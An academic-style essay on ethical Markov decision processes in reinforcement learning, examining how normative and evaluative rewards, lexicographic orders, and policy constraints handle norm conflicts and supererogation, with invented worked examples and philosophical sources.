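In the civility game, using the bin earns the most praise possible and hurts nobody. The theorems assume that every environment is like this, because the existence condition rules out cases where the agent must break a norm to earn the most praise. Yet Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues claimed in 2021 that two ethical rewards would stop an agent from accumulating praise while disregarding norms.

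### Stealing in order to give

The following example is invented to test that claim and doesn't come from any of the papers. An agent has time to do only one of three things: give away the one food parcel it owns, steal a crate of three parcels and give those away, or do nothing. The designer prohibits stealing, with a penalty of 1, and scores each gift at 1. Without discounting, the totals are as follows.

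| Policy | V_N | V_E | V_N + V_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the crate and give away three parcels | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Give away its own parcel | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest V_N is 0 and the highest V_E is 3, but no policy has both. So no policy is ethical under the 2021 or the 2022 definition, and the theorems don't apply. An agent that maximises the plain sum steals the crate.

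The theft shows up in the separate totals, and the thief is not ethical under either definition. But neither is the honest giver, because its praise of 1 falls short of 3. This leaves the designer without a policy to aim for, and the agent still learns from a merged reward in which three gifts outweigh one theft. So the 2021 claim holds for the definition of an ethical policy, but not for what the agent learns.

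A larger ethical weight can make the agent steal, even if the designer chose it as a precaution. Suppose the agent also has a job, and its task total is 5 if it does nothing else, 4 if it gives away its own parcel and 1 if it steals the crate. With an ethical weight of w, the three policies score 5, 4 + w and 1 + 2w. The agent ignores the parcels when w is below 1, gives away its own when w is between 1 and 3, and steals when w is above 3.

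The published algorithm would make the same mistake without any warning. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' 2022 version treats the policy with the highest V_N + V_E as ethical-optimal, then finds the smallest weight at which it beats the runner-up. Here that policy is the theft, and the algorithm would return a weight just above 3. It does not check that an ethical policy exists. The designer could catch this error by looking at the chosen policy's V_N, which is −1, but the definition requires 0.

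The consistency rule doesn't prevent the conflict, because it applies to one act at a time. Stealing is prohibited and has a negative score, and giving is permitted and has a positive one, so both acts satisfy the rule. The conflict arises because stealing makes more giving possible, which shows up only in the total scores of whole policies.

One solution is to treat giving away stolen goods as a separate action with a score of zero. Giving away honestly obtained goods then earns the most praise, and the existence condition holds again. The state would have to record where each parcel came from. But this only works if something is wrong with the gift itself. If an agent breaks the speed limit to help three people instead of one, the help is as good as it would have been at a legal speed, so a lower score would be wrong.

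### Giving norms more weight

The designer could instead give the two ethical rewards different weights. Stealing then has an ethical score of 3w_E − w_N and the honest gift has w_E, so the honest gift scores higher when w_N is more than twice w_E. The published algorithm only tries equal weights, which is enough when an ethical policy exists but not in this example.

The required ratio depends on how much extra praise a violation makes possible and on the discount factor. If the crate holds ten parcels, w_N has to be more than nine times w_E. Now suppose the agent steals on the first step and gives away a parcel on each of the next three, while the honest agent gives on the first step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the stolen gifts are worth about 2.44, so the ratio has to exceed 1.44. With a factor of 0.7, they are worth about 1.53, so the ratio only has to exceed 0.53. The honest gift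 then scores higher under the plain sum, although the theft is no more serious.

As with the ethical weight, the ratio needed can be very high when the chance of a violation is small. Every finite environment has a ratio that is large enough, but no single ratio works for all environments. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a paper on MDPs with lexicographically ordered objectives, restates a more general result: no formula can give every pair of numbers in a square a single score that preserves their lexicographic order.

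Suppose such a formula existed for normative totals between −1 and 0 and evaluative totals between 0 and 1. For each normative total, the outcome with the most praise would score higher than the one with the least, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different normative totals could not overlap, because any improvement on the norms has to beat any amount of praise. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more numbers between −1 and 0 than there are fractions, so no such formula exists.

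### Putting norms first

The designer can also apply the lexicographic order directly by keeping only the policies with the highest V_N, then keeping those among them with the highest V_E, and using V_0 to break any remaining ties. In the example, the first stage eliminates the theft and the second selects the honest gift.

This rule selects a policy in every finite environment, including those without an ethical policy. If an ethical policy exists, the rule selects exactly the ethical-optimal policies, so adopting it would change nothing in the civility game. The designer can keep the single merged reward by choosing weights, specific to the environment, that give the norms-first policy the highest score.

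Stojanovski and colleagues use a similar order in a separate formalism, with harm in place of broken norms. They do so because their model doesn't specify how much good would offset a given harm, so it provides no basis for weighing one against the other. The order also guarantees that the agent never does avoidable harm to achieve a greater good. They accept that it may prevent the agent from doing a lot of good.

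An agent that puts norms first can allow serious harm. Suppose a child is drowning in a pond behind a garden fence, the designer has prohibited trespassing, and a rescue earns the maximum score of 1. The agent stays outside the fence. Raising the reward for the rescue to a million would make no difference, because the agent uses praise only to choose between policies that satisfy the norms equally well. It also wouldn't whistle for help if the designer had prohibited whistling.

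Making the rescue obligatory may not be enough, because the 2022 penalty for neglecting a duty applies only where the agent could perform that duty immediately. An agent outside the fence can't reach the child, so it breaks no norm by staying there. The designer would have to list "climbing the fence to save a life" as an obligatory action exempt from the ban on trespassing, and do the same for every other emergency.

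The plain sum does no better here. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that climbs the fence and pulls the child out one step later gets −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, while one that walks on gets 0. With the same discount factor, the crate thief gets an ethical total of about 1.44 and the honest giver gets 1. So an agent following the plain sum would steal to feed three people but wouldn't trespass to save a child's life. The sum weighs the number of good acts against the number of broken norms, and a single good act can't add more than 1, however much depends on it.

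How much good is lost under a norms-first order depends on what the designer puts first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* compares lexicographic objectives to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, in which the highest priority is not to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A robot with that priority would climb the fence to prevent the death, because the ban on trespassing ranks lower. In an ethical MDP with a norms-first order, every prohibition, however trivial, ranks above preventing harm unless the designer has made preventing harm a duty.

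### Violations that no policy can rule out

An agent may also be unable to avoid all risk of breaking a norm. Suppose a delivery robot is prohibited from bumping into people, but on an icy pavement it may slide to a spot where every available move bumps into somebody. The chance of this is 1% on a quiet street and 3% on a main street. On either street, the robot can help up someone who has fallen, which earns 1 point of praise. The totals (V_N, V_E) are (−0.01, 1) for the quiet street and (−0.03, 1) for the main street.

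Neither policy is ethical under the 2022 definition, which requires V_N = 0, but taking the quiet street is ethical under the 2021 definition. The 2021 definition is therefore more useful for a robot outdoors, where there is nearly always some risk to other people.

Even the 2021 definition fails if the person who needs help is on the main street, because neither policy is then best on both norms and praise. The normative and evaluative totals are (−0.01, 0) for the quiet street and (−0.03, 1) for the main street. A plain sum sends the robot down the main street, by 0.97 to −0.01. Putting norms first sends it down the quiet street. To get that result from a weighted sum, a designer would have to give norms more than 50 times the weight of praise.

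It's hard to say which answer is right without knowing how bad a bump is. A 2% higher chance of a bruised shin seems acceptable if it means helping somebody up, but if the robot weighs half a tonne, the quiet street looks better. The standard penalty is 1 in both cases, and under the norms-first order the difference wouldn't affect the choice even if the designer matched the penalties to the harm.

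The norms-first robot becomes useless if it can stay in its depot. Its V_N there is 0, which is better than on either street, and deliveries only count as a tie-breaker. A designer could tolerate any V_N within, say, 0.05 of the best, which would let the robot leave. But choosing that tolerance again means deciding how much risk a good deed or a delivery is worth.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the 2022 paper that their definition of ethical behaviour may seem too restrictive. They ask readers to treat it as a requirement for proving guarantees, and compare it to the assumption in game theory that a rational agent always maximises its utility. The comparison doesn't quite work, because an agent with finitely many options can always choose one with the highest utility, but no policy in the icy pavement case meets the paper's definition of ethical behaviour.

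### Why the group set dilemmas aside

The group's two reasons for leaving hard cases out are the principle that "ought" implies "can" and Stuart Russell's argument about moral dilemmas.

The principle that ought implies can has consequences when norms clash. Suppose an agent ought to do A and ought to do B, but cannot do both. It seems to follow that it ought to do both. By the principle, it can then do both, which contradicts the assumption that it cannot. Someone who accepts the principle must therefore deny either that both duties hold or that two separate duties add up to a duty to do both. Leaving such cases out of a first model is understandable.

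The theft example, however, isn't a case of this kind, because it has only one norm and the agent can easily keep it. The agent cannot keep the norm and also give three parcels, but nobody is required to give, so the principle has no bearing on whether the most praised policy must be compatible with the norm. If a designer insists that the agent ought to do both, the principle implies that the designer is asking too much, but not that such environments are rare or safe to ignore.

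The 2022 paper paraphrases Russell as saying that a machine can't do more harm than a person by deciding a true dilemma wrongly. Russell makes a narrower claim in the passage of his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*. He writes that machines could resolve most moral dilemmas wrongly without a catastrophe for humanity. This allows for exceptions, and a decision that falls far short of such a catastrophe can still do more harm than a person would have done. Every copy of a machine's software may also repeat a mistake that a person would usually make only once.

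Russell was also arguing against the idea that machines need moral values to resolve dilemmas. In the same passage, he calls "putting in values" the mistake to avoid, because the values are very difficult to get right and errors could be catastrophic. He wants machines to learn to predict what each person prefers while remaining uncertain about it. In an ethical MDP, the designer writes down a moral value and gives it enough weight to override everything else, so Russell's argument is hard to cite in support of the approach.

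Even if we accept the paraphrase, it doesn't cover the crate. Most people would say the agent should give what it owns and leave the crate alone, so this isn't a dilemma with equally good arguments on both sides.

### The stolen insulin

Another approach keeps the dilemmas and has the agent look for the least objectionable plan. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) test this on a case that Coleman discussed and that Atkinson and Bench-Capon adapted for machine ethics. Hal, who is diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs more to stay alive. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it.

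The planner uses an MDP to evaluate the same plan under several moral theories, each in its own terms. A utilitarian theory can use numbers for lives lost, while an absolute ban on stealing needs only a yes or no. The people responsible for the system may rank the theories or leave them tied.

Kolker and colleagues compare plans by adapting hypothetical retrospection, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure for judging a decision by how it would look afterwards, from each of the ways it could turn out. They give the example of a company that can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. If the company chooses the beauty product, it will have reason to regret missing the chance to save lives, but if it chooses the drug and the research fails, it will have no such reason because it took a reasonable risk.

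The planner applies this idea as follows:

1. It lists the ways each plan could turn out, with their probabilities.
2. It takes each theory in turn and marks an outcome as regrettable if another plan could have led to a better outcome and also had better prospects from the start, as judged by that theory.
3. It drops the objection if a higher-ranked theory favours the plan that led to the outcome.
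4. For each plan, it adds up the probabilities of regrettable outcomes under each theory. Kolker and colleagues call the total "non-acceptability", and the planner chooses the plan with the lowest.

If every plan has a total above zero, Kolker and colleagues consider this a kind of moral dilemma. The planner still returns a plan, so it doesn't need anything like the existence condition.

They first work through a small version by hand. Hal's next delivery is two hours away, and each hour without insulin carries a 60% chance of death, so he has a 16% chance of surviving if he waits. If he steals, Hal and Carla both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla with probability 0.15, and both with probability 0.1. Under the utilitarian theory, each death scores −10, so the expected score is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing.

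Waiting is therefore open to a utilitarian objection in the 84% of cases where Hal dies, and stealing is open to an objection under the ban in every case. With the two theories tied, non-acceptability is 0.84 for waiting and 1 for stealing. Hal should therefore wait, even though stealing would raise his chance of survival from 16% to 75%.

This result shows a weakness of the method. Non-acceptability measures how likely regret is, but not how much there is to regret. If waiting meant certain death for a thousand people and stealing would save them all, waiting would also score 1, so the two plans would only tie.

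Kolker and colleagues then ran the planner on a larger version, with a delivery in 200 minutes and a decision every 10 minutes. Hal now has a 60% chance of dying at every step without insulin, and Carla has a 10% chance if he takes hers. Hal also has a 20% chance of being arrested, after which he can only wait. This version has separate theories for Hal's and Carla's welfare.

| Theories | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
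|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, tied | Steals | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare ranked above Carla's | Steals | 0 |
| Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's | Waits | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and the ban, all tied | Steals | 0.237 |

Kolker and colleagues find the first result intuitive, because Hal's life is in greater danger. The third result has the same drawback as putting norms first. Once Carla's welfare ranks higher, Hal is not allowed to expose her to any risk, even though he is almost certain to die.

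In the last row, the planner chooses theft despite the ban, whereas in the small version it chose waiting. Waiting is now much more dangerous for Hal, but the ban also has less effect. It raises non-acceptability by 0.128, which is exactly the probability that Hal survives two steps (0.4 × 0.4) and avoids arrest (0.8). This suggests that the ban applies only to completed thefts, and that Hal usually dies or is arrested before completing one. If so, the theft's non-acceptability is lower partly because the theft will probably fail.

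When Kolker and colleagues replaced the absolute ban on theft with a norm that allows compensated theft, Hal left the larger of two possible sums, which had a 70% chance of covering the cost. Non-acceptability was 0.147, which fits the same explanation, since 0.109 plus 30% of 0.128 is about 0.147.

They also gave Hal the task of obtaining insulin at a cost of 1 per step, within a budget of 18.5. Waiting 20 steps for the delivery would exceed the budget. With only Carla's welfare and the ban as moral theories, the planner still chose theft, with a non-acceptability of 0. Every plan within the budget apparently involved some chance of stealing, so the ban didn't favor any of them. In an ethical MDP the task comes last, but here the task budget ruled out waiting before the moral comparison.

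## Does the definition make praiseworthy acts compulsory?

The rule that an ethical policy must earn the most praise possible is a problem even where praise and norms never conflict. In the 2021 civility game, the Regimented agent breaks no norm but fails the definition because it doesn't use the bin. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call every policy that fails their definition "unethical", for simplicity, so an agent that leaves litter on the verge gets the same label as one that throws it at people.

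In 2022 Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues wrote that the agent may push the garbage aside if this harms no one, but also that taking it to the bin is the only ethical behaviour. Both statements can be true only if some permitted conduct is unethical. That is hard to reconcile with their reason for having an evaluative reward, which is that ideals can be recommended but not strictly required.

The definition also sets no limit on what the agent must give up. Suppose an agent on its way to the last train could hold a door for someone, which the designer scores at 0.1, but would then miss the train and lose 15 task points. If holding the door breaks no norm and nothing else earns more praise, every ethical policy makes the agent hold the door. This requires an ethical weight above 150, which the published method would supply.

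The 2022 paper stresses that an agent in an ethical environment is free to behave ethically or not, since the design changes only the rewards. But this freedom applies to hitting people as much as to leaving litter where it is, so it isn't a specific permission to do less than one's best. An agent that has learned an optimal policy won't use this freedom anyway.

### The paradox of supererogation

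The puzzle behind the definition is the paradox of supererogation. Acts beyond the call of duty are supposed to be both morally best and optional. But if an act is morally best, the moral reasons favour it over every alternative, so morality seems to require it. The paradox comes from assuming that morality requires whatever is morally best, which is known as the "good-ought tie-up".

One response is to accept that praiseworthy acts are compulsory and give up supererogation. *Must We Be Perfect?* (2021) defends moral perfectionism, the view that the best possible action is always obligatory, without relying on any particular moral theory. It allows that some non-obligatory actions are better than others. A perfectionist could therefore say that the Regimented agent acts wrongly, but much less so than the agent that hits people.

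Perfectionism would justify the strict definition, at least where one policy is best on both norms and praise. But Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues can't easily adopt perfectionism. They introduced a separate evaluative reward because some acts are good without being obligatory, and perfectionists think the best acts are always obligatory.

### Reasons that confer merit

Horgan and Timmons (2010) argue in *Untying a Knot from the Inside Out* that a moral reason can make an act meritorious without making it required. In one of their cases, Olivia could go beyond her duty by phoning Mary. If she doesn't, and her husband asks why, she may say that she just didn't feel like it. Her answer explains why she didn't call but isn't an excuse, and she doesn't need one.

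Horgan and Timmons start from how such choices feel to the people who make them, and this evidence is mixed. They quote interviews from Le Chambon, a French village whose inhabitants protected Jews from the Nazis. The villagers rejected praise and said they had done what had to be done. Defenders of supererogation have to explain why people who seem to have gone far beyond their duty often deny having done so.

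The 2021 paper cites Horgan and Timmons in the sentence that separates the ethical objective from the agent's own, but their main idea would suit the two ethical rewards well. The normative reward could represent reasons that make an act required, and the evaluative reward could represent reasons that only give it merit. The permissible policies would then be all those with V_N = 0, whatever their V_E, including the Regimented policy.

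On this reading, a policy of standing still forever would also satisfy the definition, because it breaks no norm and the agent needs no excuse for not using the bin. The policy earns −3.33 task points in the civility game, so a designer would have practical reasons to reject it, but no moral ones.

This translation covers only what Horgan and Timmons call pure cases, in which the good deed breaks no duty. They mention someone who misses an appointment to help a driver who has run out of petrol, and accept that helping may still be supererogatory. If the designer has made keeping appointments obligatory, helping gives the agent a negative V_N, and the rule would forbid it.

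### The least an agent can do

The philosopher Paul McNamara distinguishes between permissible options. In *Making room for going beyond the call* (1996), he argued that we need the idea of the minimum that morality demands. In *Supererogation, Inside and Out*, he restates the resulting scheme, which he calls "doing well enough". He ranks the acceptable courses of action open to an agent by how much morally relevant value they produce.

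Suppose you are obliged to give a friend some delicate news. You may email, phone or visit, but do only one of these, and each is better than the one before. You must pass on the news. The least you can do is email, and you ought to visit. Phoning and visiting both go beyond the call of duty, which McNamara defines as permissible but ruled out by doing the minimum. Phoning is also "permissibly suboptimal", because you may phone although you ought to visit.

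This scheme separates "must" from "ought", which the strict definition treats as the same. It is also easy to apply to Markov decision processes, because a policy is a whole course of action. The acceptable policies are those with V_N = 0, and V_E ranks them. An agent goes beyond duty when its policy breaks no norm and has a higher V_E than the least praiseworthy policy that breaks none.

In the civility game that lowest V_E is 0, because the agent could stand still. The 2021 Regimented agent therefore does the minimum. In the 2022 version, the Regimented policy has a V_E of 0.12, half the highest possible total, so its agent does more than the minimum and still counts as unethical. The 2022 paper lists McNamara's 1996 article among attempts to formalise supererogation, but doesn't use his idea of a minimum.

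The definition needs the comparison with the minimum because even the minimum can deserve praise. McNamara describes a soldier on guard who may hold either of two positions under attack. One is slightly safer for her and slightly worse for the camp. Holding it is the least she may do, but it takes courage and could get her killed. If a designer gave a positive score to a hard duty like hers, every norm-abiding policy would earn some praise, and a positive V_E wouldn't show that the agent had done more than it had to.

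### Reasons to do less

Olivia can decline for no particular reason. On Douglas Portmore's dual-ranking view, the freedom to do less depends on what the agent would lose by doing more. As Archer explains in *Supererogation and Consequentialism*, the view, which Portmore set out in 2011, permits an act unless the agent has an alternative that is better supported both by moral reasons and by all reasons together, moral and non-moral. Non-moral reasons, such as the agent's own interests, can therefore justify an act without making it morally better.

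Portmore's main example is Fiona, who is about to buy a home. If she clicks TRANSFER, her savings go to her current account and she can pay for the home. If she clicks DONATE, they go to Oxfam and greatly benefit strangers. Donating is morally better, but she has strong reasons of her own to keep the money, so she may do either. In a second version, a philanthropist has agreed to donate the same amount from his own funds if she clicks DONATE, and she gets her home whichever button she clicks. She then has no reason not to donate, and Portmore thinks she is obliged to do it.

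To apply this to an ethical MDP, we keep only the policies with V_N = 0 and rank them morally by V_E and on all reasons together by V_0 + cV_E. The number c sets how much a point of praise counts relative to a task point. A norm-abiding policy is permissible unless another one scores higher on both V_E and V_0 + cV_E.

The Ethical policy scores higher on praise than the Regimented one. It also scores higher overall when c is above 0.7, the same threshold as for the ethical weight, so the agent has to use the bin above 0.7 but may leave the litter on the verge below it. In Portmore's terms, a designer who raises the weight above 0.7 declares that the agent has no sufficient reason of its own to leave the litter. Standing still forever is impermissible for any positive c, because using the bin is better on both scores.

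The norms have to come first in this translation. If it ranked all policies morally by V_N + V_E and overall by V_0 + c(V_N + V_E), throwing the garbage at the other agent would be permissible whenever c was below 0.24.

| View | Permissible policies | Permissible in the 2021 game |
|---|---|---|
| Strict definition | Highest V_N and highest V_E | Ethical only |
| Horgan and Timmons | V_N = 0 | Ethical and Regimented |
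| McNamara | V_N = 0, ranked by V_E | Ethical and Regimented, with Regimented below Ethical |
| Portmore, with norms first | V_N = 0, and no norm-abiding policy is better on both scores | Ethical, and also Regimented if c is below 0.7 |

Portmore's view gives a better answer when doing more would require no sacrifice from the agent. Archer discusses a case by Tim Mulgan in which Achilles can lift any number of people out of poverty by typing that number into a computer. Every number takes the same effort, but he types one well below the total and says it is good enough. Mulgan meant the case as an objection to theories that let an agent settle for good enough results, but it is also an objection to the plain rule V_N = 0. Unless the designer has made the help obligatory, Achilles breaks no norm, so the rule permits his choice. Under Portmore's dual ranking, his choice is wrong because helping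 everybody is better on both scores.

Muñoz (2019) concludes in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* that supererogation makes sense only if what makes acts right is multi-dimensional and comparative. The value vector has several dimensions, but the rule V_N = 0 tests each policy on its own instead of comparing it with the alternatives, which is why Achilles's policy passes.

The dual ranking has the opposite fault of turning pleasant acts of kindness into duties. In an example by Ferry, you see a book that a friend would love, and buying it would make you happy too. Both rankings favour buying it, so the dual ranking makes it wrong not to. The chatbot that asked players questions during Pong was in a similar position, because not interrupting them also got it more valid answers. Archer reports that Portmore responded to such cases by accepting that some moral reasons favour an act but cannot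 require it, a view close to that of Horgan and Timmons.

Another difficulty arises only in the formalism, where the designer chooses the task reward. Fiona's reasons for wanting a home don't depend on what anybody writes down. But if the designer multiplies every task reward by ten, the threshold for c rises from 0.7 to 7, and a robot that had to use the bin may now be free to leave the litter. A company could excuse its robots from nearly every good deed by inflating their task rewards.

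Katie Steele raises a more general doubt about the popular solution to the paradox, which she describes as adopting two moral points of view, one that separates permissible from impermissible acts and one that ranks the permissible ones. She argues that this only pushes the paradox back a step. In an ethical MDP, V_N and V_E would represent the two points of view, but someone can still ask why carrying litter to a bin is praiseworthy rather than required, and the model contains no reason beyond the designer's choice.

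### What a more permissive agent would do

A rule about which policies are permissible doesn't determine which one the agent learns. If the designer keeps the policies with V_N = 0 and chooses among them by task performance, the agent in the 2021 game learns the Regimented policy, because it arrives sooner that way. The evaluative reward then has no effect. The agent may do more than its duty, but it does so only when a good deed happens to help with the task.

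The designer could use praise to break ties between policies that do equally well on the task. Achilles would then help everybody, and Fiona's software would accept the philanthropist's offer, but the litter would stay by the roadside because using the bin takes time.

A more flexible method gives norms and praise separate weights and uses the weight on praise as a measure of generosity. With w_E = 0.5, the agent in the 2021 game leaves the litter on the verge. It would use the bin if the bin were close enough that doing so lost 1 task point instead of 1.68 for the same praise. Much like most considerate people, the agent does good deeds when they interfere little enough with its own task, but it wouldn't hold a door for a stranger if that meant missing its last train.

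Under any of these rules, the trained agent does the same thing every time, apart from ties. Always taking litter to the bin doesn't make it a duty, just as giving blood every year doesn't make that obligatory. The problem with the strict definition is how it classifies agents that don't take litter to the bin. An inspector who applied it to a fleet of street robots would fail the ones that wait politely and push the garbage aside, along with the ones that injure people.

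### Does the guarantee need the strict definition?

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues defend their strictness as a requirement for proving guarantees, like the assumption in game theory that agents maximise their utility.

Guaranteeing that the agent follows the norms doesn't require a norm-abiding policy that also earns the most praise. For any positive w_E, consider the norm-abiding policy with the highest V_0 + w_E V_E. By the same elimination argument as in the 2021 proof, some w_N is large enough to make this policy score higher than every norm-breaking policy. The argument assumes only that some policy breaks no norm.

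The looser guarantee therefore covers cases that the published theorems leave out, such as the agent that could steal a crate of food and give it away. With w_E = 10, the honest giver scores 4 + 10 = 14 and the thief scores 1 + 30 − w_N, so honest giving scores higher whenever w_N is above 17.

The strict definition has the advantage that the designer never has to decide how much of the task to give up for a good deed. The algorithm calculates the ethical weight from the environment, whereas somebody has to choose w_E. But the definition avoids that decision by assuming that praise always outweighs the task, which is the point in dispute.

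The comparison with game theory supports less than it is meant to. To predict what players will do, game theorists assume that they maximise their payoffs, but they don't conclude that a player who settles for less has behaved badly. The learner in an ethical MDP is already a maximising agent, and it would maximise the merged reward just as well if the designers called a larger set of policies ethical.

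### Whose freedom is at stake?

Perhaps a machine should be held to the strict standard anyway, because the usual reasons for letting people do less than their best apply poorly to a robot. Archer quotes Samuel Scheffler, who holds that people may give extra attention to their own basic interests, including their needs and the activities and commitments around which they organise their lives. A street robot has a destination, but it has no personal life that constant good deeds would disrupt.

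Rule consequentialists offer another reason to leave some praiseworthy acts optional. They judge acts by the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Brad Hooker counts it against a rule if people are hard to persuade to accept it, and very demanding rules are hard to teach. But a designer can give a robot a demanding rule by changing a number. If the robot could take every piece of litter to the bin without delaying anybody, it's hard to see what would be lost by making it do so.

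However, the delay usually affects someone, because R_0 measures progress on a task that people have given the robot, and its good deeds use up their time and money. For example, Fiona might use software to manage her accounts, and its designer might have chosen beneficence as the moral value and given donating a high score. The strict definition then requires the software to click DONATE unless some norm forbids giving away her savings. Fiona has the right to keep her money, and she still has it when software manages her accounts, so the software needs some latitude not to donate.

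People also dispute whether machines can perform supererogatory acts at all. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues regard an agent that performs such acts as value-aligned, and say they follow Iason Gabriel and Margit Sutrop in this. The opposing argument is that we admire people for giving up something they could have kept, as a soldier does when he jumps on a grenade to save others, whereas a Q-learning agent has nothing of its own to give up. If it also has no duties of its own, only penalties set by a designer, it cannot go beyond its duty.

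McNamara distinguishes going beyond the call from supererogation, which also requires that the agent deserve praise. He imagines a man who promised 14 pounds of wheat, misremembers the promise and hands over 15. The man does more than he had to but deserves no credit, because he never meant to be generous. A robot could likewise do more than its norms require without deserving praise.

Ferry, building on John Stuart Mill, suggests drawing the line of duty at what we should hold someone accountable for. With robots, we can only hold the people who build and run them accountable. A city could fine a delivery company whose robots hit pedestrians, but it would be strange to fine one whose robots passed litter that someone else had dropped. The city could set the norms for every robot on its streets and leave w_E to the owners, who would decide how much delivery delay to accept for a cleaner pavement.

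## Can a duty be expressed as a penalty?

A city can prohibit its street robots from hitting people, but a learning agent receives that prohibition only as a number, such as −1 or −10. Without discounting, a robot that hits two people loses twice as much as one that hits one. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that because being forbidden doesn't come in amounts like this, a reward can't represent a duty, though it can represent other moral notions.

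### What a reward can mean

Knoks and Slavkovik start with an agent that has only one reward, which they treat as the agent's self-interest. An action is good for the agent if its reward is positive and bad if its reward is negative. A bad action, such as a boring walk to a good bakery, may still belong to the policy with the highest total reward, and it is then the right thing to do given the agent's interests. So words such as "right" and "ought" apply to policies, and to actions as parts of policies, but not to the reward, because rightness, unlike reward, doesn't come in degrees.

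Knoks and Slavkovik think morality works the same way if it has a reward function of its own. A moral reward could then mean one of two things:

- It could measure goodness or badness in some respect.
- It could be a reason for or against an action, since one reason can be stronger than another.

Neither reading fits perfectly. Smoking a cigarette is pleasant and unhealthy, so it is good in one respect and bad in another, but a single number gives only the net value. Reasons also differ in kind, and we can't always add them up. If you miss dinner with a friend to save a drowning child, you do the right thing, but your promise was still a reason to go to dinner, which is why you feel you should apologise.

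On this view, a normative reward of −1 for hitting someone means that hitting is bad to a certain degree, or that there is a reason of a certain strength against it, not that it is forbidden. The normative reward would then differ from the evaluative reward only in its sign and source, and the formalism would have two evaluative rewards rather than a reward for duty and a reward for praise.

### What a defender can answer

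A number can express a yes-or-no judgment if we check only whether it is zero. The designer's list of norms determines which acts are violations, and the normative reward counts them. Under the 2022 definition, a policy passes if the expected total, V_N, is exactly 0 and fails otherwise, with no degrees of passing and no neutral result. In Berker's account, these features distinguish the required and the forbidden from the good and the bad.

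The size of the penalties makes no difference to this test. If the agent loses 1 point for hitting someone and 50 for whistling at night, a policy has V_N = 0 exactly when it has no chance of doing either. Replacing the 50 with 0.01 changes the totals of failing policies, but the same policies still fail. Knoks and Slavkovik grant that researchers who start from an agreed list of norms have a clear criterion for moral behaviour, which is compliance with the list, but they doubt that this captures how philosophers understand morality.

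This answer applies only to the 2022 definition. Under the 2021 definition, when every policy breaks a norm, the least bad policies still pass. The sizes of the penalties therefore matter, and "least bad" is an evaluative notion.

The answer also concerns only how the designer judges policies. The agent learns from the merged reward, in which the embedding makes the penalty for each violation large enough to outweigh any gain in the given environment. If the designer later multiplies the task rewards by ten without recalculating the ethical weight, the same agent may start hitting people, whereas a person who accepts that hitting people is forbidden doesn't need to recalculate anything when their salary goes up.

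I think the defender should concede this point. The duty is in the designer's list and the test, and the penalty is a tool for finding a policy that passes the test. A designer can also apply the test to policies directly, derive the penalties from a logic of norms, or have the agent reason about its obligations, so whether the penalty is the best tool is a practical question.

### Limits on which policies are allowed

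In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein proposed leaving the task reward alone and restricting the policies the agent may use. A "moral principle" is a function that labels each policy moral or immoral, and the agent uses the moral policy with the highest task value. They argue that changing the reward instead can have unpredictable effects on behaviour and mixes the task and the ethics in a way that is hard to interpret.

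The computation relies on occupancy measures. For each state and action, the occupancy measure is the discounted number of times the agent takes that action in that state. A policy's task value is the sum of these numbers multiplied by the rewards. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, and many moral principles can be added to it as further linear constraints. Svegliato and colleagues give three examples:

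- For divine command theory, the designer lists forbidden states, and the agent may never take an action that has any chance of leading to one.
- For prima facie duties, which can conflict with one another, neglecting a duty brings a penalty, and the expected total of the penalties must stay within a tolerance.
- For virtue ethics, the agent may only do what a moral exemplar has done in the same state.

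With a tolerance of zero, the second principle is the test V_N = 0. It also uses penalties, but a better task result can't compensate for exceeding the limit.

Svegliato and colleagues tested the three principles on a simulated car that made three journeys through a city. They measured how much task value the car lost and called this loss the price of morality.

| Principle | Setting | Price on the three journeys |
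|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | No high speed | 15%, 15%, 20% |
| Forbidden states | Also no normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21%, 22%, 28% |
| Duties | Tolerance of 3 | 16%, 17%, 24% |
| Duties | Tolerance of 9 | 8%, 7%, 19% |
| Exemplars | Cautious drivers | 21%, 22%, 28% |
| Exemplars | Also avoid highways and crowded places | 41%, 94%, 30% |

The cautious exemplars and the longer list of forbidden states reduce the car's performance by the same amount on every journey. This is because the exemplars drive at normal speed in light traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic, which are the speeds that the forbidden states allow. The two principles therefore put nearly the same limits on the car, although they express different moral theories.

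The exemplar principle also makes admirable conduct compulsory. If the only recorded exemplar takes litter to the bin, the agent must do the same.

In a user study, seven experts in planning and robotics programmed the car both by changing the reward and by defining duties. The car could commit one minor speeding violation per trip on average, but could never drive at high speed in heavy traffic. When the experts defined duties, every resulting policy used exactly the one violation allowed. When they changed the reward, most policies either broke the requirements or were slower than necessary. Defining duties took 24 minutes on average, and changing the reward took 45.

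Seven people is a small sample. Also, a limit suits the requirement much better than a penalty does. A penalty that makes speeding worthwhile on exactly one road of a short trip may make it worthwhile on two roads of a longer one, and the experts' penalties had to work from every starting point in the city. The experts also set the penalties by hand. The Barcelona group's embedding would have calculated a weight for them, but only for a rule that forbids all avoidable violations, not for one that allows a single violation.

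A possible objection to constraints is that they can't rank objectives by priority. This is true of a single constrained MDP whose limits the designer fixes in advance. It maximises one quantity subject to a list of equally binding limits, so if the limits can't all be met, the model has no rule for choosing which one to relax.

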